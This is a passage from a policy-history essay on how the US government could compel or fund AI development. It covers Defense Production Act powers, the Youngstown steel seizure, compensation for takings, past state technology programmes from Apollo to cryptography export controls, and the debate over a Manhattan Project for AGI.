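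| VI | Control of consumer and property credit | Lapsed in June 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, information gathering, agreements between companies | Congress has kept renewing most of it and made some provisions permanent |

Most of the surviving powers expire unless Congress renews them. Neenan and Nicastro count 53 renewals by 2023, many for short periods. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and Congress then backdated the renewal to cover the gap.

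The president can use the act only for "national defense", but Congress has greatly widened that term. In 1950 it covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. It now also covers energy production, space, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for using this expanding definition to subsidise favoured industries. With a definition this broad, a president who wants to present a new technology as a security matter may not have to persuade Congress again.

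### Priority orders and the right to refuse

The compulsory powers are in Title I, and their current wording is in section 4511(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president may require that contracts he considers necessary for national defense "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". To secure that priority, he may "require acceptance and performance" of them by anyone he finds capable. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense, and the law lets him choose the method, the amount and the conditions. Congress added the word "services" in 1991, which matters for companies that sell access to a model over the internet. Employment contracts are exempt from the priority power, so the president can't use it to make an engineer work for a particular company.

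The government uses the first of these powers routinely. According to Neenan and Nicastro, the Pentagon includes a priority rating in virtually every contract and order that qualifies. A "DO" rating puts an order ahead of all unrated business, and a "DX" rating puts it ahead of DO orders as well. Few programmes receive a DX rating; past examples include the B-2 bomber and the president's aircraft. Civilian agencies have also used ratings, for natural gas during the California energy crisis of 2001 and for disaster relief in Puerto Rico in 2017. Between March 2020 and September 2021, the government used Title I at least 73 times to respond to the COVID-19 pandemic.

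The Commerce Department's regulations set out when a company may turn an order down. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a company must normally accept every rated order. It cannot charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. If it can't deliver on the date requested, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. It may refuse in these cases:

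- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Accepting would break another Commerce Department order or rule under the DPA or related laws.

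The third ground seems to cover a frontier model that a company uses internally and has never released. But the list applies "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can remove these protections in a particular case. It can also rewrite them, and the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the online edition of the rules, shows changes to this part of the regulations in July 2026.

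A company that disobeys commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a large business, but the prison term is a more serious threat to an executive. Officials can also ask a court for an injunction. A company that obeys has some protection from liability for what it did to comply, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company to make something new. Rozenshtein (2026) examined the question in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, written in February after the Pentagon threatened to use the act against the company. He cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, who found that some agencies claim the power to order products a company does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress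 would have needed to state such a power clearly, and that it did not. For AI, the dispute is over whether the government can order a company to train a different model, or can only demand priority access to an existing one.

### The allocation power

The words "upon such conditions" in section 4511(a) are the broadest in Title I. Baker describes the allocation language as the kind "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". But before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. It is unclear whether an AI model sold as an online service counts as a "material".

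During the Korean War, officials used allocation to ration copper, aluminium and other metals between military and civilian factories, but they hardly used it for decades afterwards. One lasting arrangement, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, dates from 1951. Airlines commit aircraft that the Pentagon can call on in a crisis, and in return they get preference for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business.

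The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued an allocation order in April 2020. *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020) barred anyone from exporting five types of masks, respirators and gloves without FEMA's approval. Customs officers held each shipment while FEMA decided whether to release it, keep it for domestic use or buy it with a rated order. The agency exempted manufacturers with continuous export agreements from before the pandemic if they sold at least 80 percent of their American output at home. The order was due to expire after four months. Neenan and Nicastro later wrote that no president had taken an allocation action since the Cold War, but they relied on a government report about 2017.

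In August 2026 the Commerce Department used the power again, for tungsten scrap and "black mass", the powder left after recyclers shred lithium-ion batteries. From 27 August, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, American sellers had to allocate all their monthly sales to buyers that count as US persons unless the department made an exception. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) gives the order's end date as 27 August 2027. The rule appeared only two business days after the release of the president's finding, a speed that another firm, Bergeson & Campbell, called "highly irregular". The department said it might issue more allocation orders for critical minerals.

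Both orders kept existing goods in the country. Neither required a company to make particular goods or put the government in charge of a facility. They are fair evidence that a president can quickly restrict who buys something, but much weaker evidence that he can use the power to "allocate facilities" to take over a data centre.

### Money and information

Title III lets the president use payment to influence production. The president can offer loans, guarantee other lenders' loans, buy products, promise to buy them in future, and install equipment in private factories. Companies in the United States and Canada qualify, and since December 2023 so do companies in the United Kingdom and Australia. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), the government planned in October 2026 to spend up to $150 million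 on oil refining, storage and transport. When the government promises to buy a product, it takes on the risk that demand will vanish, as in the wartime rubber programme, but the company can still decline the offer.

Title VII lets officials demand reports and records from companies to find out whether industry can meet defense needs. President Biden used this power in 2023 for his reporting rule on powerful AI models. Title VII also gives competing companies some protection from antitrust law when they make government-approved agreements, protection the railway executives lacked in 1917. In June 2026 President Trump invoked this provision to help expand munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

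The lapsed Title II would have made a takeover easiest. It let the president requisition equipment, supplies and the facilities needed to make them, with compensation to the owner, if the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of meeting it. A narrower power survives in section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. It allows the president to order goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces and to take over the plant of a company that refuses to fill the order. The section covers "articles or materials", so it applies more clearly to ammunition than to access to an AI model.

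### The steel seizure

Truman had both of these powers in April 1952 but used neither. Steelworkers were about to strike over pay. The government then controlled prices under the DPA, and the steel companies refused to raise wages unless it let them charge more. Truman feared that a strike would cut off supplies to the troops in Korea. On 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government.

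Truman relied on his general constitutional powers for the seizure. His lawyers considered the DPA's requisition procedure too slow and cumbersome. He also chose not to use the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, under which he could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days. The next morning he told Congress what he had done and invited it to act if it disagreed. Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it.

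On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it. Truman returned the mills, and the workers struck for seven weeks.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, and later courts have relied more on his opinion than on Black's. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

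1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority and all that Congress can give him.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight". Congressional inertia or indifference may in practice invite the president to act, and Jackson thought the outcome would depend on "the imperatives of events", as quoted in Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.
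3. The president acts against what Congress has expressly or implicitly decided. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third zone because Congress had provided other ways of dealing with such a crisis. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

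The ruling left more room for emergencies than the vote suggests, because five of the nine justices either accepted some emergency power or left the question open. According to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, an encyclopedia entry, Justice Harold Burton reserved judgment on what a president could do when facing an "imminent invasion or threatened attack". Justice Tom Clark accepted that the president has extensive authority in a grave national emergency. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure.

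### When Congress has to be clear

Presidents since Truman have usually looked for a statute to rely on, so the dispute is then about what the statute allows. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to say so clearly if it gives the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it limited the environmental regulator's power over how the country generates electricity. Rozenshtein notes that the court had also recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

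The doctrine would help a company challenge a broad reading of "allocate facilities". Congress once put requisition in a separate title, which suggests that it did not think the power to allocate already included it. But Rozenshtein points out that the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, so a court can't treat compulsion as something the president invented. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also argued in a 2025 opinion that the doctrine does not fit national security, where Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion. The result may depend on how much a demand differs from the priority orders that companies have filled for decades.

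### What the government must pay

Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts usually set this at the market price, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. They measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so the government would not owe more for a model merely because a president thought it could win a war.

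The government must also pay when it takes property only temporarily. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), which concerned part of a leased warehouse, the Supreme Court based compensation on what a short-term tenant would have paid. The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years during the war. In 1949 the court held that the owner could claim for customers it lost because it could not serve them, as well as rent for the building and machines. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the court required the government to cover losses that its wage decision caused while it controlled a mine.

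The government does not have to compensate every loss it causes. In 1918 it requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate, and a customer named Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it at a low price. The Supreme Court denied Omnia compensation in 1923 because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. In 1958 the court also rejected claims from the owners of gold mines that the government had closed in 1942 to free miners and equipment for other work, because the government had not occupied the mines or used them itself. An AI company that the government forbids to release a model may be closer to those mine owners than to the laundry.

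### A data centre seized without a statute

Suppose a president announces that a rival country is about to overtake the United States in AI. He orders the commerce secretary to seize a private data centre and use it for a government training run. The order cites the Constitution but no statute, and the company sues the same day.

Jackson's first zone does not apply, because Congress has not authorised such a seizure. The government's lawyers would argue for the second, on the grounds that Congress has never passed a law about seizing data centres and its silence leaves room for the president to act. The company would argue for the third. It would point out that Congress created a requisition power in 1950, attached conditions, let it lapse in 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009. Congress also left the president other powers, including priority orders and the power to take over plants that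 refuse certain military orders. Truman lost on similar reasoning, so the company would probably win.

The government would have a stronger case if an attack were under way and it needed the computers within hours. Justices Burton and Clark left open the possibility of government action in an emergency like that. A forecast that a rival will have a better model next year is a weaker justification, because Congress has time to vote.

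A court victory might not restore an AI company to its position before a seizure. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days, and the companies got the same mills back. Officials who controlled a data centre for that long could copy any model weights stored there, and a court that ordered them to delete the copies would find it hard to check that they had. The company would therefore need a temporary order within days, and Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes act that fast.

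Compensation starts with the rent. If the centre would have rented for $3 million a day, 55 days come to $165 million. The company could also claim the value of customers it lost, as in the laundry case. An AI developer that leased part of the building would have its own claim, like the warehouse tenant, but a developer that had only bought computing time might have no claim, like Omnia. Copied weights could support a separate claim, because the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property that the government can take in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

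The absence of a statute also makes compensation uncertain. Compensation normally follows from an authorised taking, and in *Youngstown* Black noted doubts about whether owners could recover money for an unlawful one. This was a reason to stop the seizure at once instead of leaving the companies to sue for damages later. Justice William Douglas, who agreed with Black, went further, arguing that only Congress can provide the money to pay for a seizure, so only Congress can authorise one or make it lawful afterwards. If Congress approved the seizure of the data centre, the case would move into Jackson's first zone, and the company would probably have to accept payment instead of getting the building back early.

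## 1957 to 2000: space, chips, computing and cryptography

After the Supreme Court's steel ruling in 1952, American presidents who wanted a technology sooner usually paid for it. The government hired contractors to reach the Moon, funded research on machine intelligence and shared the cost of a research consortium with chipmakers. France subsidised a national computer company and later nationalised its successor. By contrast, the US government tried for about 25 years to limit the spread of cryptography, and had largely given up by 2000.

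Leung's Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), models the politics of technologies that have wide economic uses and also affect national security. It follows the state, companies and researchers through three phases: first a technology emerges, then companies commercialise it and it spreads, and finally the three groups contest control of it. They have reasons to cooperate, since the state needs what companies make and both benefit from good research. But as the technology matures, the state tries to stop companies and researchers from passing it to foreign adversaries. This causes conflict, because companies want foreign customers and researchers want to exchange results freely.

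### Apollo

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to an American city, and many politicians and newspapers treated the launch as a national emergency. Within a year the United States had created a civilian space agency, NASA, and a military research agency, later called DARPA.

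President Eisenhower did not accept that the country had to compete for prestige in space. In December 1960 a panel of scientists estimated that landing people on the Moon would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for the first stage of Project Apollo. When someone compared the venture to Queen Isabella's support for Columbus, Eisenhower answered that he was "not about to hock his jewels", according to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*. His last budget contained no money for Apollo.

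John F. Kennedy also hesitated, and in March 1961 he declined to restore the money for the spacecraft. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April, and two days later NASA's deputy head told Kennedy that catching up might take an effort like the Manhattan Project and cost $40 billion. Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised Johnson that a Moon landing needed a rocket ten times as capable as the Soviet ones, so the Soviet lead would be little advantage.

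NASA's administrator, James Webb, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended the Moon landing on 8 May 1961. They said the civilian project had no military, commercial or scientific justification but would raise national prestige in the Cold War. Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May. *John F. Kennedy’s Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (Logsdon, Issues in Science and Technology) therefore describes a "Gagarin moment" rather than a "Sputnik moment". Sputnik had created the fear, but it took another three and a half years for a president to agree to such an extraordinary response.

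Congress approved an 89 percent increase in NASA's budget almost at once and another 101 percent the next year. A common estimate puts NASA's peak share of federal spending at 4.4 percent, in 1966, but American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 5.3 percent for 1965. NASA spent between 80 and 90 percent of its budget on contracts, and the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Webb used the contracts to build political support. NASA put its new centre for managing the flights in Houston, whose congressman chaired the subcommittee that controlled NASA's budget.

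Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, and spending peaked three years before the first landing. By 1963 the project had many critics. Leading scientists said it distorted national priorities, Eisenhower called the race "nuts", and Congress cut NASA's budget by 10 percent. That September Kennedy proposed a joint expedition with the Soviet Union. He died two months later, and the landing became a memorial to him.

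After the landing in July 1969, nothing similar held the coalition together. The White House cancelled the last three planned missions, and NASA's share of the federal budget soon fell to a quarter of its peak. By mid-1970 the workforce that launched Apollo from Florida was half its 1968 size. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, NASA had used contractors partly to avoid having too many civil servants when the programme ended. Kennedy's deadline had, in effect, set an end date for the programme. It also led engineers to choose hardware that suited one mission and little else. Logsdon judges that Apollo's effect on later American spaceflight was negative on balance.

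Two conditions made Apollo easier to direct than most technology programmes. The government was the only customer, so nobody had to persuade the public to buy anything. The engineers also knew roughly what they had to build, though there was a great deal of it. A NASA working group had concluded in February 1961 that the landing required "no invention or breakthrough".

### Two attempts at machine intelligence

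Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its Fifth Generation computer project in April 1982. It planned to spend ten years developing computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand and translate ordinary language. The ministry set up a central laboratory in Tokyo, eight electronics companies sent researchers, and the government spent about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million.

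The laboratory committed itself to logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Logic programs ran slowly on ordinary computers, so the researchers designed special machines in which many processors worked at once. By 1992 they had working prototypes and software, but nothing close to the conversational machines suggested in the early publicity. Ordinary workstations had meanwhile become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted the special machines, and the ministry gave the software away.

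The project affected Washington more than the market. Roland and Shiman write in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that many members of Congress found the Japanese threat more alarming than the Soviet one, and that American researchers used it to obtain more funding. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran for ten years and cost just over $1 billion. It aimed to develop better chips, new computer designs and AI software together, and to combine them into machines that could see, hear, speak and reason.

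The two people at DARPA who shaped the programme disagreed about how to run it. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund promising research and let applications emerge. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress would pay only for products. He promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy software for managing battles. The published plan contained both approaches without reconciling them.

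The Navy got two useful planning systems, but DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded the 1983 goals, and a logistics program called DART helped the military move supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters said DART alone repaid everything the initiative had spent on AI. But the components never formed a general machine intelligence.

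Roland and Shiman attribute much of this to the difference between building and inventing. A manager can coordinate the parts of a spacecraft when engineers already have them or know how to make them. The vehicle needed computer vision that nobody had yet invented, and no schedule could guarantee its invention. The initiative also went through at least eight management schemes, changed leaders often, and lost money in the budget cuts of 1986 and 1987. In the late 1980s DARPA quietly replaced machine intelligence with high-performance computing as its goal, and Congress did not ask for an accounting.

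Bowen, reviewing the history in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no financial support. He wonders what the initiative might have achieved had it backed networking instead of AI. The comparison slightly understates the support behind the web, because Berners-Lee could build on an internet that DARPA had paid to develop. It still shows how hard it is for officials to pick the right branch of a field in advance. Kahn had helped design the internet's basic protocols, yet his own programme initially left networking out.

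### Plan Calcul and the nationalization of Bull

In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, France's leading computer maker. At about the same time, Washington blocked the export of a powerful Control Data computer that the French atomic energy agency wanted for its weapons programme. President Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which aimed to reduce France's dependence on foreign computers. Under the plan, the government merged several smaller firms into a national champion, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and supported it with subsidies and orders. It also founded a public research institute, now called Inria.

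CII could sell to French ministries, but it struggled to win other customers from IBM, which could spread its development costs over a worldwide market. CII built one of its first large computers to an American design, under licence. In 1973 it joined Siemens and Philips in a European alliance. Two years later, a new French government took CII out of the alliance and merged it with Bull, which by then belonged mainly to the American company Honeywell.

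President François Mitterrand's government nationalized much of French industry and most large banks in 1982. To take control of the computer maker Bull, it negotiated with Honeywell, which sold most of its stake and remained a minority partner. The state now had the final say over Bull's management and could pay for its recovery. Bull returned to profit in the mid-1980s and expanded in the United States, but it lost 6.8 billion francs in 1990 and continued to lose money in the following years. In 1994 the European Commission approved 11.1 billion francs in state aid, tied to restructuring and privatization. By the end of the decade, the state had reduced its holding to a minority stake.

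Nationalization ended American control of Bull, but it made the state responsible for the company's losses, and buyers outside the public sector could still choose cheaper machines from elsewhere. Leung's model, which she tests only on American cases, treats the state and the company as separate parties with different aims. But the state was Bull's owner, financier and major customer, so much of the bargaining took place inside the government.

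The research institute may have left the more valuable legacy. In the early 1970s Louis Pouzin's group there built Cyclades, an experimental network whose design influenced the internet. The French government stopped funding Cyclades later in the decade and backed the telephone administration's network.

### SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and the Pentagon worried that its weapons would depend on foreign suppliers. The Japanese advantage was largely in manufacturing. Figures in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) show that Japanese plants using the same equipment as American ones produced two to three times as many wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, in the same time.

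The chipmakers themselves asked the U.S. government for help. Charles Sporck, the head of National Semiconductor, spent so much time lobbying that he nearly let his company fail, a former SEMATECH chief told MIT Technology Review (2011). In 1987 fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T, formed SEMATECH, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The federal government contributed $100 million a year through DARPA, and the members matched it. Congress limited public money to half the consortium's research costs. Federal funding totaled about $850 million, according to the National Academies.

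SEMATECH first worked on manufacturing methods for its members. The members competed with each other and were reluctant to share their best processes, so it moved towards helping American suppliers improve the equipment that all the members bought. Critics, including the head of the smaller chipmaker Cypress, complained that taxpayers were subsidising large companies that could pay for the work themselves.

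American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s. Supporters credit SEMATECH's management and the cooperation it created between chipmakers and suppliers, but the timing fits only loosely. In *A Report to Congress*, the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH found that several SEMATECH members were already returning to memory chips or expanding in that market in 1989, while the equipment suppliers were still weak. Japan's 1986 agreement to limit cheap chip exports also helped, as did Intel's move from memory to processors and South Korean companies taking memory sales from the Japanese.

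The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared semiconductor companies' research spending between 1971 and 1993. Members of SEMATECH, a subsidized consortium, spent a slightly smaller share of their revenue on research than would otherwise have been expected. According to the National Research Council, the economists' explanation is that members stopped duplicating one another's work. That would be a real saving, but it weakens the case for the subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating have a reason to fund the cooperation themselves. The result was only marginally significant, and it can't show how the industry would have fared without the consortium.

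SEMATECH's members kept their factories, patents and customers, and the consortium stopped taking annual federal money by 1997, according to DARPA's *SEMATECH*. Of the programmes in this period, it comes closest to the cooperation in Leung's model, because the companies identified the threat and proposed the remedy, and the government paid half the cost.

### Cryptography in the 1970s

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all advanced work on cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers. In the United States that meant the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Then banks and other businesses began to send sensitive data between computers and needed encryption too.

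In 1977 the government adopted a public encryption standard that IBM had designed with the NSA's advice. It used a 56-bit key, a secret number with 2^56 possible values. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University objected that a rich agency could build a machine to try them all. They had already posed a much greater challenge to the NSA in November 1976, when they published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others were listening to. Until then, people had needed to share a key before they could communicate safely. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a practical public-key encryption system.

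The first pressure on researchers came in July 1977, when an NSA employee wrote to the engineers' association that published much of this work. He warned that presenting such papers to foreigners might break the arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself to spare them the legal risk, but the government prosecuted no one.

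In 1978 the US government imposed orders under the Invention Secrecy Act on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. Davida and the Seattle group complained publicly, and officials withdrew the orders within months. The NSA then settled for asking academics to send it their papers voluntarily before publication.

Secrecy could not have preserved the American lead for long. Mathematicians working for British intelligence had discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974. British intelligence kept their work secret until 1997, but academics in California and Massachusetts discovered the same ideas independently.

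### Export rules, Clipper and Bernstein

The government had more success controlling encryption products than research papers. It classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for mass-market software if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to break as a 40-bit one. Many companies sold a weaker version abroad than at home, or sold the weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at Inria, broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using the computers available to him.

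Licensing was harder to enforce against individuals. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, would have allowed strong encryption while still letting the police listen. Each chip contained its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. An official with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves and decrypt the call. Private companies could choose whether to use the chip, but the administration hoped that government purchases and easier export would make it the standard.

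The cipher in the chip was secret, so outsiders had to trust it. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a weakness in the part that gave officials access. Each chip attached a block of data to a call so that investigators could identify its key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit number. In about 65,000 attempts, a user could produce a fake block that passed the check, and then use the encryption without giving the government access. Commercial buyers had already shown little interest, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose keys were held by the US government. The government bought several thousand devices, and the plan gradually lapsed.

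Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that he needed an export licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The administration then moved encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, and the judge found those unconstitutional too. In May 1999 a federal appeals court panel agreed, two to one.

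The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a single government review, except to a few embargoed countries. People could publish open source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's case ended without a binding appeals ruling on the old restrictions.

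### What defeated control

Open publication first weakened the government's control over cryptography. Once the methods were in journals, any competent programmer could write strong encryption on an ordinary computer, and the NSA could no longer rely on being ahead. Publication also let foreign companies develop their own products, which made export controls hard to defend. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. When the government refused an American company an export licence, a foreign company therefore often made the sale.

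Companies fought the rules because online shopping needed encryption that customers could trust, and software makers told Congress that the rules were costing them sales. The courts probably had more effect on the timing and the treatment of source code than on the decision to relax the rules. Other judges had sided with the government, and the administration might have won on appeal, but each year of litigation increased the risk that the courts would strike down the whole system at once.

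The NSA lost the power to decide who could publish or sell encryption technology, but it still gained something from the struggle. Export limits kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of the 1990s, which helped the agency read other people's messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had found other ways around encryption, including weakening standards and products.

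These events fit Leung's account of the conflict well. In her thesis, she predicts that the state will also gain control over AI as the technology matures, through tools such as export controls, and that researchers will lose influence. In cryptography, the government still strongly wanted control into the 1990s but became less able to exercise it. The resources each technology requires help explain why AI might differ. A student could write and test a cipher on one computer, whereas developing a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make. A government can require licenses for those chips, but it could not recall published model weights, just as it could not recall PGP.

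## 2017 to 2025: the race argument and the proposed Manhattan Project for AI

The US government tried to slow the spread of cryptography. In AI, it also came to want faster American development, because officials increasingly saw the field as a contest with China.

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Schmidt became its chair. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google also sat on it, so several of the people warning about China worked for companies that could profit from the government's response.

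In March 2021, the commission's final report warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI. It asked Congress to double civilian funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. These proposals and rules treated AI as a technology that would strengthen a country in many ways over many years. The idea that countries were racing toward a single goal, AGI, gained support in Washington in 2024.

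### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until April 2024 and published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* that June. He expected AGI around 2027. He thought companies would then run millions of copies of it as AI researchers, which would quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), noted that he also invests in AI, which gives him a stake in the forecast.

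Aschenbrenner's argument for state involvement starts from military power. He claims in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He thinks superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile launchers and by mass-producing missile interceptors. If AI improves itself fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

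The argument depends most on this premise, which has the least evidence behind it. The coalition had already built and deployed its better weapons, whereas a country with superintelligence would first have to turn designs into hardware. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten that step. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to threaten the coalition with while the coalition prepared.

Aschenbrenner next argued that China could compete. In 2024 he judged Chinese models to be, at best, equal to those of second-tier American companies. But he thought China could make chips good enough for AI, though at higher cost, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. It could also steal what it lacked. Someone could explain the main ideas behind a training method in an hour's conversation, and a thief who copied a model's weights would have the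 model itself. He wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership woke up to AGI, so he was predicting a Chinese effort rather than claiming that one was under way.

He thinks losing such a race would be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, and obedient machines would remove that limit. He applies similar reasoning to the chief executives of American companies, who he thinks could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. The same danger exists if a president controls it, and critics of a single project later raised this problem of concentrated power.

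Aschenbrenner also presents the race as a safety measure. Developers may need to pause for six months to check that they can control a new system, and a country could do that without losing its lead if it were two years ahead, but not two months. He dismisses a treaty because either side could break it with a secret crash programme and gain a decisive lead before the other responded.

In *IV. The Project*, an essay in the series, Aschenbrenner concludes that private companies can't manage this. He argues that they can't keep out Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, that no chief executive should command such a weapon, and that competition will push companies to neglect safety. He predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and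 a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He doesn't expect literal nationalization and compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which would mean the government took control through contracts.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also calls the project the only sane option. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, says he both expects the project and calls for it. The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence. Officials might take over AI development out of a mistaken fear, and the prediction would then come true even though the project was a bad idea.

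The argument from theft is the easiest to accept on its own, because stolen weights would hurt the United States even if superintelligence were decades away. But the government could guard data centres and vet employees without merging the companies, so the danger of theft justifies help with security more clearly than it justifies a single project.

### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, whose leaders in both parties appoint its twelve members. Its annual report of 19 November 2024 contained 32 recommendations. In the first, according to MeriTalk, the commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to develop AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain.

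The proposal gave few details of how the project would work. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give their supplies a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to rely on contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the rest to the executive branch. The proposal was therefore an acceleration mandate, in which companies would receive money and priority supplies without changing owners.

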